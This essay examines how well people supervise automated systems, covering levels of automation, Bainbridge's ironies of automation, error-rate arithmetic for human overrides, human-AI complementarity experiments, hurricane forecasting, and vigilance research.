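# The limits of human supervision of autonomous systems, and whether machines amplify or replace human judgment

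## What it means to supervise an autonomous machine

People supervise machines that act on their own in many kinds of work. Airline pilots watch autopilots, drivers watch cars that steer themselves, remote staff help driverless taxis past obstacles, and software engineers check the output of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little direction. In each case the machine does most of the task, and a person, the supervisor, is responsible for overseeing it. Research on this arrangement developed around industrial plants, aircraft and remotely operated vehicles, mainly within human factors, the study of how well people and equipment work together.

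That research repeatedly raises the question of whether a machine is meant to amplify human judgment or replace it. Amplifying judgment means that the person and the machine do better together than either would alone, while replacing it means that the machine makes and carries out decisions a person used to make. An observer may not be able to tell which is happening, because a person can be sitting in front of the same screen in either case.

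Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. In *Automation*, he defines the term broadly as everything machines do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people would do it themselves. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on robots for space, he called it simplistic to pit humans against robots and asked how the two could cooperate, even though his definition of automation seems to make replacement the natural goal. He reasoned that many jobs in space were too unpredictable or too rare to justify a special-purpose machine, and that sending a person was dangerous and expensive.

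Engineers have found it hard to turn that attitude into a method. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, observed that they had made little progress on dividing work between people and computers since recognising the problem more than 60 years earlier. The organisers of a workshop on unmanned aircraft predicted in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) that successful systems would combine human and computer as a team. Such a team does not necessarily amplify human judgment, though, because a person can be part of it and contribute only delay.

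### Supervisory control and its five tasks

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the idea of supervisory control to an analogy with office life. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back a summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while the machine carries out the task. Strictly, the term applies only where the computer closes a control loop, meaning that it senses the result of its last action and corrects the next one without waiting for the person. A looser usage also covers a computer that expands a short command into detailed movements without feedback. The supervisor may not know which of these is happening, because everything the supervisor sees or does passes through the computer.

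An undersea robot with one mechanical arm might be sent to remove a rusted nut from a pipeline valve while a supervisor on a ship watches its camera picture and force readings. Sheridan and Hennessy divide such a supervisor's work into five tasks.

The supervisor first plans the job, deciding which nut to remove first and how much force an old bolt can take. The supervisor then instructs the arm by guiding it to the nut once, storing that position, and entering a routine in which the arm grips, makes half a turn, pulls gently, and repeats until the nut comes free. While the routine runs, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments, perhaps to the grip. If the thread has seized and the arm begins to twist the bolt, the supervisor intervenes by stopping the routine and controlling the arm by hand. Afterwards, the supervisor learns from the episode and plans to cut the next rusted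 nut instead of turning it.

These tasks affect one another at different speeds. The supervisor monitors and adjusts with little or no delay, gives fresh instructions some time after an intervention, and applies the lessons to the next plan later still. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, add that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well the supervisor planned and instructed. For example, a sensible force limit set before the dive can prevent an emergency on the seabed. So it would be a mistake to judge supervision only by the last seconds before an accident, although they attract most of the attention.

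Sheridan and Hennessy also count a simpler case as supervision: an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. This operator's task differs from that of the supervisor on the ship mostly in complexity. The elevator operator can see the whole situation, but nobody can follow everything a complex, semi-autonomous system is doing. Workshop participants therefore wanted such systems to give the supervisor only the information needed for a decision, in a form that is easy to understand, with alerts for conditions that need attention and some indication of where each option would lead.

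### Ten levels and four stages

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their arms, is the source of a scale that engineers still use to describe how much a machine does. The scale has ten levels of automation, and its wording has changed over the years. The table paraphrases Chen and colleagues' version and applies it to the nut.

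| Level | What the machine does | The robot and the nut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The supervisor decides what to do and drives the arm by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every way to remove the nut |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists turning and cutting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends cutting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Cuts once the supervisor agrees |
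| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Cuts after 20 seconds unless the supervisor objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | Cuts, then reports the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Cuts, and reports if the supervisor queries it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to | Cuts, and its program determines whether to report |
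| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Cuts, and accepts no order to stop |

The levels differ in several ways. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 in how much the person hears afterwards. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor is distracted at level 5, the nut stays on, but at level 6 the robot cuts it unless the supervisor intervenes in time.

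Chen and colleagues warn that level 10 turns the person's role into a vigilance task, watching for rare events over long periods, which can lead to complacency and errors. The warning seems to fit the levels just below 10 better, because at level 10 the machine ignores the operator. Even a perfectly alert supervisor who spots the wrong nut under the cutter cannot intervene through the machine.

A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The undersea robot might scan the valve with sonar and estimate the corrosion by itself, leave the supervisor to choose between turning and cutting, and then carry out the chosen action without help. Three stages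 are highly automated, but the supervisor still makes the judgment. In the reverse case, a technician reads gauges by eye and types in the numbers, a program decides which valve to close, and the technician walks over and closes it. This involves little machinery, but the program has replaced the technician's judgment.

The division of work between people and machines can also depend on how serious the problem is. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics triggered the first response to an extreme abnormality, such as inserting the rods that damp the reaction. Operators carried out the follow-up and handled less threatening failures alone. The workshop report records the belief, in 1984, that for most complex processes people were far better than computers at finding the best course in non-routine conditions, partly because engineers could not quantify the criteria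 for a good outcome. That belief was based on the computers and mathematics of the time and may no longer hold as they improve.

Some researchers have lost patience with levels. At the National Academies workshop, Cummings called them frustrating to teach because students who hear of a "level five" try to design to it, even though any one mission will use several levels, varying by function and by phase of flight. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in their reply to a position paper by David Kaber, describing a "crisis of confidence" in the frameworks that they say his proposed remedies cannot cure. Levels are still modestly useful for describing one function at one moment, but they should not be treated as a grade for a whole machine or as stages every machine should progress through.

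SAE International, a standards body, publishes a scale for cars that runs from 0 to 5 and does not correspond to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. A partly automated car (Level 2) steers and controls its speed, but its driver must watch the road throughout and stay ready to act. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must respond when the car signals for a takeover, the return of control to the person. A driverless car (Level 4, within set conditions, or Level 5) needs nobody watching and must reach a safe state by itself when something goes wrong.

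### Monitoring, approval and help on request

The level of automation often matters less to a supervisor's daily work than what brings the supervisor into the task. Three arrangements cover most cases in this field.

Under continuous monitoring, the machine acts without waiting for the supervisor, who has to notice when it goes wrong. The driver of a Level 2 car and the shipboard supervisor are both in this position, the latter while the arm turns the nut. The arrangement depends on the supervisor's attention, because the only prompt to step in is what they see, or an alarm if there is one.

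Level 5 of the ladder requires approval before each action, so the robot proposes a cut and waits until the supervisor agrees. A lapse of attention now delays the work instead of damaging a pipeline. This is safer, but the robot can work no faster than the supervisor can judge its proposals, and the pressure to judge them quickly grows with their number.

Under the third arrangement, the machine works alone and calls for help when it meets something it cannot handle. Driverless taxis use a version of this called remote assistance, in which a distant person advises the vehicle while it stays in control of the driving. Cummings described a similar approach at the aircraft company Aurora Flight Sciences, where the robot does the dull work and a person steps in when uncertainty is greatest. This uses people's time efficiently, but it depends on the machine detecting its own trouble. A robot that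 mistakes a sound bolt for a rusted one and detects no uncertainty will not call for help. None of the ten levels properly fits this arrangement. The closest is level 9, where the machine decides whether to inform the person.

One system can use all three. The undersea robot might need approval for any cut, run its turning routine while the supervisor watches, and signal for help when its grip slips.

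### Bainbridge's ironies

All three arrangements assume that the person will be able to do the job when needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge challenged that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge pointed out that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Because automation removes the easy parts of the work, it makes the remaining difficult parts harder.

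Her paper is mostly argument, and it reports no experiment of her own. It does contain claims that evidence can test:

- People who only monitor a process lose the skill of controlling it. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while novices overshoot and send it swinging around the target. If Bainbridge is right, a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring should perform more like a novice.
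- A person who takes over suddenly decides on too little information. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once has had no such preparation, and should do worse than someone already at the controls.
- People cannot watch effectively for rare faults for long. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, citing earlier vigilance experiments. An automatic alarm moves the difficulty elsewhere, since somebody must then notice when the alarm fails.
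- A supervisor cannot check, in real time, a computer that weighs more factors faster than a person can. At best the supervisor can judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Together, the first two claims mean that operators lose skill even though taking over requires more of it than ordinary operation, since something is usually already wrong. Bainbridge also suspected that the automation of her day relied on skills its monitors had gained as manual operators, which later generations would not have. She therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

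The early evidence in her own paper was mixed. In one study, computer aid worsened overall performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. In another, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot helped in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. Pilots in a third study reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. These results are consistent with her argument, but they suggest that the harm depends on how much else the person has to do and on whether the automation takes over the problem the person needs to understand.

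Bainbridge recognised that the argument also applies more strongly to some machines than to others. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. The undersea robot can usually hold still while its supervisor thinks, but an aircraft in flight cannot. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought human takeover useless and wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

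## When a supervisor adds to what the machine can do alone

A supervisor can correct a machine's mistakes but can also reverse its correct decisions. Supervision improves the result only if the corrections outweigh these reversals, and three quantities are enough to compare them. The machine's error rate, p, is the share of its decisions that are wrong. The supervisor's catch rate, h, is the share of those errors that the supervisor notices and corrects in time. The false override rate, f, is the share of the machine's correct decisions that the supervisor reverses.

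The errors that slip past the supervisor make up p(1 − h) of all decisions, and the errors that the supervisor introduces make up (1 − p)f. Adding them gives:

error rate with supervision = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

The machine alone errs at rate p, so supervision helps only if p·h is greater than (1 − p)·f.

Suppose an undersea robot decides which nuts on a valve to cut. Its supervisor corrects 60% of the wrong choices (h = 0.6) and mistakenly reverses 1% of the right ones (f = 0.01). If the robot errs 5% of the time, it makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The supervisor corrects 300 of them but spoils 95 good decisions, so 295 errors remain and the error rate falls to 2.95%. Now suppose engineers improve the robot until it errs only 1% of the time. The same supervisor corrects 60 of its 100 mistakes but spoils 99 good decisions, so the error rate rises from 1% to 1.39%. The supervisor reduces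 errors only if the robot's own error rate, p, is above f/(h + f), or about 1.6%.

The table repeats the calculation for better and worse robots, always with the same supervisor and 10,000 decisions. The last column shows how many times worse a missed error must be than a false override before supervision does more good than harm.

| Machine's error rate | Errors by the machine alone | Errors the supervisor misses | Errors the supervisor adds | Total with supervision | Cost ratio needed |
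|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 490 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 295 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 139 | 1.65 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 100 | 104 | 17 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 167 |

Equivalently, h/f must exceed (1 − p)/p. At a 1% error rate, the machine makes 99 right decisions for every wrong one, so the supervisor must be more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. The supervisor in the example is only 60 times as likely. Catching more errors would help, and so would intervening less. A supervisor who catches just 20% of the errors and reverses one correct decision in 2,000 would cut the 1% error rate to about 0.85%.

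The calculation treats h and f as fixed, but both tend to rise when the supervisor is more suspicious. Catch rates tend to fall as errors become rarer, because people watch less well and check less often.

### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same, but cutting a sound nut might release oil into the sea, while leaving a rusted one in place might only mean a second dive. If a missed error causes a loss of C and a false override causes a loss of c, supervision is worthwhile when p·h·C exceeds (1 − p)·f·c plus the supervisor's wages and the loss from any delay.

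Supervising even a very good machine can be worthwhile, because preventing a rare catastrophe can justify many needless overrides. If the robot errs once in 10,000 decisions, the supervisor adds about 100 errors over those decisions and prevents fewer than one on average. Supervision is still better overall if an oil leak is more than 167 times as bad as a wasted dive, which it probably is.

The argument has two weak points. It holds only if false overrides do little harm, which is roughly the condition under which Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown. A pilot who wrongly overrides an autopilot close to the ground may cause the accident that supervision is supposed to prevent. The argument also depends on the supervisor's catch rate for the catastrophic error, which could be far below their average for all errors. A supervisor who reliably spots small mistakes but never recognises the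 catastrophic one adds only false overrides.

### Shared errors and private knowledge

A supervisor's own accuracy is a poor guide to how many of a machine's errors they will catch. A person who is right 90% of the time could catch 90% of the errors if their mistakes and the machine's were independent. But if the robot and its supervisor both judge a nut from the same murky camera picture, marine growth that misleads one will often mislead the other, and the supervisor will confidently approve the robot's mistake.

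For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 online raters to 3,957 questions of the kind that come up when people check AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict and compared it with the answers of AI models. The human verdict was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, was right on 65.3%.

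People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. For a supervisor who always imposes their own answer, these figures are p·h and (1 − p)·f, so such a supervisor would lower accuracy by 2.8 points. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would reach 78.0% accuracy.

People and Sonnet often got the same questions wrong, which lowered that ceiling. If their errors had been independent, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. They were right on 36.7%, so the overlap removed about two-fifths of the errors people could have caught. The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini was even higher, at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. This is relevant to anyone who plans to have one AI system review another. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which the AI models they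 used for screening scored below 70%, so their figures describe hard questions and leave more room for human corrections than an ordinary task would.

Knowledge that the machine lacks has the opposite effect. A supervisor who has read the maintenance log may know that a diver replaced one of the nuts last month, however it looks on camera. That supervisor can catch an error that the picture would not reveal, and has good reason to leave the robot's other decisions alone. Such knowledge can therefore raise h without raising f.

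*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models when a person and an AI adviser do better together than either does alone. It defines two thresholds for the AI's capability. Above the lower one, the AI's advice improves the person's judgment, and above the higher one, the AI does better without the person. The pair can beat both the person alone and the AI alone only when the AI's capability lies between the two thresholds, and this range narrows as the person and the AI draw on more of the same information. When they share little information, even a weak adviser helps, so only the upper threshold matters.

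The upper threshold exists because the person in the theory misuses the machine's advice, for example by treating its agreement as independent confirmation when both relied on the same facts. A person who weighed everything perfectly could never do worse than the machine, because they could always choose to follow it. In practice, it is hard to know when to follow the machine.

### What the experiments have found

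In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and most used older kinds of AI than today's generative models. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across these different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

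Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). These are averages, but they show how a study can report that AI "helps" people when using the AI alone would have worked better.

The result depended on the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an estimated effect of −0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was a gain of 0.19. Only 34 results concerned creative work and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in routine parts. In most of the decision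 experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. A supervisor who approves a machine's proposals does something close to this, so the negative result is the relevant one for supervision.

The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combinations gained 0.46 over the better partner when that was the person, and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks that had the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. On the birds, people corrected the AI's errors more often than they overturned its right answers, by 17 in every 100 decisions, so they must have caught at least 63% of its errors. On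 the reviews, they overturned right answers more often, by four in 100. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better judges of when to trust themselves.

Many participants in such experiments are students or online workers, but professionals can also fail to make use of a system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

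Experiments with generative AI have since produced much the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20. The change from −0.23 in the earlier analysis to −0.35 isn't evidence of a decline over time, because the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that tested the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything.

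The newer analysis revises one point, the effect of dividing a task between the person and the machine. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned each a separate part in advance, and their small average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 data, combinations that divided the work did better, relative to the stronger partner working alone, than those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea for future experiments to test, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

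Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI help meant to raise a supervisor's catch rate can lower it. Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those Sonnet got right. When Gemini helped by splitting each question into parts and filling in most of the answers, accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In the terms used above, both f and h fell. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole change. Still, accuracy also fell on detailed unsafe plans, where a supervisor is most needed, from 89.7% for unaided raters to 81.2% or 84.9% for assisted raters.

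*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with GPT-5-mini. On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

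Both teams also tried leaving people's answers unchanged and using confidence to choose between the person's answer and the AI's on each question. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions because it was similar whether the AI was right or wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 variations and scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even after picking the best rule for choosing between answers in each variation.

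*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that using the AI's confidence to choose between its verdict and a human's worked better than relying on either alone. People leaned too heavily on an assistant that showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Showing only the evidence makes sense if the aim is to keep the person's errors separate from the machine's, because the person has to reach a conclusion independently.

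### The hurricane forecasters

Hurricane forecasting provides a public test outside the laboratory. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of the storm's position and strongest winds for up to five days ahead, and later checks it against what happened. Its forecasters draw on many computer models, which since 2025 have included an AI model from Google DeepMind. The official forecast therefore combines human and machine judgment, and anyone can compare it with the forecast from DeepMind's model alone.

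In 2025 the official forecast and DeepMind's model were close in accuracy. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's own review, found that DeepMind's model predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and the tracks of eastern Pacific storms better from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official forecast beat nearly every other model on track. For the strength of Atlantic storms, it was the best available at 12 and 96 hours and about level with DeepMind's model at the other lead times.

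The machine did better still in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported figures through September 6 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's model outperformed the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and matched them on storm strength. It was still ahead on track in mid-October, according to preliminary figures in Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). Judged by average track error alone, the forecasters' official tracks were less accurate than the DeepMind output available to them. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same shortfall in the laboratory.

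Some of the gap is deliberate, because the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Computer forecasts can swing from one run to the next, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a stable forecast. Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, illustrates the benefit. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall but at first jumped around, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had homed in on the track sooner. An average error in nautical miles doesn't measure the harm done by a false alarm followed by a reversal. A program could presumably smooth successive forecasts too, so consistency may not require a person forever.

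Forecasters also have information that the machine doesn't use. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm does not look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). DeepMind's model starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere that the European weather centre produces (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). The forecasters' advantage is probably smaller than Brown's remark implies, because weather centres feed aircraft observations into such snapshots too. It should matter most when a storm is changing quickly. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did between 2023 and 2025, but two of those three seasons came before the Center used DeepMind's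 model.

Someone must also decide which model to trust, because it is only easy to tell which is best once the season is over. The European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were no better than a simple baseline that uses no information about the current atmosphere. The Center's director told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that when Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, DeepMind's model had the best track but the Center's blend of models predicted the storm's strength better.

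### Whether the human contribution will last

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, who then held that post at the National Hurricane Center, gave "a resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI would replace forecasters. He argued that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, and that as the number of tools grows, so does the need for experts who understand their weaknesses. This is a good argument for using several kinds of model, but a weaker one for human forecasters, since a program can combine models too. One such program had the best record on storm strength in Lowry's 2026 figures. Hogsett also claimed that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, which is hard to reconcile with the track results.

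Shi and colleagues argue for complementarity on different grounds. In their data, always choosing the better of the human and AI answers would have beaten either alone by more than ten points, so people still have something to contribute. They regard the failure to achieve this gain as an engineering problem that better methods could solve. The 2026 results on dividing up work suggest that one such method is to assign people and AI the parts each does best instead of having a person review everything.

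Supervisors may have less to add as machines improve. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, a supervisor who catches 60% of its errors will fix about six decisions in 10,000, and will do more good than harm only by reversing fewer correct decisions than that. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a more capable AI past the framework's upper threshold does better without a person who misuses its advice. If designers connect the machine to the maintenance log or the aircraft data, the supervisor will also have less information that the machine lacks.

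The evidence supports the pessimists about one role, a person who gives a second opinion on every decision using the same information as the machine. It is much less decisive about a supervisor who seldom intervenes, and only because of something the machine could not have known. That supervisor can remain useful even when errors are very rare, especially if mistakes are catastrophic and overriding the machine does little harm. Researchers could test this with hurricane records by looking at the occasions when the official forecast departed from DeepMind's, and comparing those where an aircraft had just flown through the storm with those where forecasters had no new information.

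## Watching for rare faults

Supervisors tend to catch a smaller share of faults as a watch goes on, and they also catch a smaller share when faults are rare. These effects are separate, but anyone who watches a reliable machine for hours faces both.

The Royal Air Force ran into the first problem during the Second World War. Its radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to look for German submarines. They missed more submarines as a flight went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts.

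Mackworth built the Clock Test as a laboratory stand-in for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

Detection dropped by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching is consistent with these results.

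*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports that a half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call after an hour, encouraging the participant to try harder, also restored it for a time. The interruption probably mattered more than the encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling participants to expect more signals while an aircraft crossed a "danger zone" didn't help either.

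### Two ways to miss a signal

A supervisor who fails to report a fault may have been unable to tell it from a normal reading, or may have noticed something odd and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these cases by counting false alarms as well as hits.

The theory assumes that every reading leaves the observer with an impression of how fault-like it is. Faulty readings produce stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a fault, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If H is the share of faults reported and F is the share of normal readings reported as faults, then:

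d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the supervisor acts on every report, H corresponds to the supervisor's catch rate and F to the false override rate.

The table gives invented figures for a supervisor who sees 100 faults and 1,000 normal readings in each period. At the start, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.6 and c is about 0.3.

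| Period | Faults reported (of 100) | False alarms (of 1,000) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84 | 50 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69 | 16 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69 | 126 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The supervisor misses 31 faults in both later periods, so telling the periods apart requires counting the false alarms as well. A supervisor with a stricter criterion can still see the faults and might report more of them if false alarms were penalized less. A smaller penalty would not help a supervisor with lower sensitivity, who would just raise more false alarms.

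Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these changes happens during a watch. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile these results. Listeners in his experiment lost sensitivity only when they heard sounds at a fast rate, 30 a minute, and had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Their criterion became stricter in every condition. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies then found that sensitivity fell across a much wider range of tasks.

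Some of those losses may be an artefact of the arithmetic. Observers in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms. If F is already close to zero, a stricter criterion can lower H but can hardly lower F, so the calculated d′ falls even though the observer discriminates as well as before. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included a few words for animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analysed all the words together, but when they compared the targets with only the tempting words, the criterion shifted and sensitivity held steady. Fraulini and colleagues have disputed both the theory and the method.

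A third kind of miss happens when the person isn't attending at all. Someone who has looked away or is daydreaming reports neither faults nor false alarms, and in the data this resembles a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that separates out such lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to rule out a real loss of sensitivity in every task. For a supervisor whose display changes slowly, though, a stricter criterion and lapses are the better-supported explanations.

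### The effect of rarity

Rare targets are also hard to find for people who have only just started searching. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search artificial baggage images for targets and varied how often a target was present, without making the targets harder to see. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

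Experts are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, and they missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than the service had. A dedicated reading session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

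Much lower frequencies are hard to study in a laboratory, because a target that appears once in 1,000 images requires an enormous number of trials. Ordinary players of a mobile phone game about airport screening provided those trials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time.

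Eye-tracking shows that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). Their hits and false alarms both fall, as they would if searchers needed stronger evidence to report a target.

It is partly sensible for an observer to adopt a stricter criterion, requiring stronger evidence before reporting a fault, when faults are rare. Suppose a share p of readings are faulty and both kinds of error are equally harmful. An ideal observer would then report a fault only if the evidence was at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a faulty reading as from a normal one. At a fault rate of 1% that ratio is 99, just as a supervisor's catch rate must be more than 99 times their false override rate to improve on a machine that errs 1% of the time. Avoiding constant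 false alarms therefore means missing some faults. These misses become a serious failing when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening, and the observer's criterion doesn't reflect that.

### Why people stop noticing

One long-standing theory holds that watching drains a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. The theory would explain why people do worse when events come quickly or at irregular intervals, which leave them less chance to rest. But a drained resource should take time to refill, and a telephone call was enough to revive Mackworth's participants.

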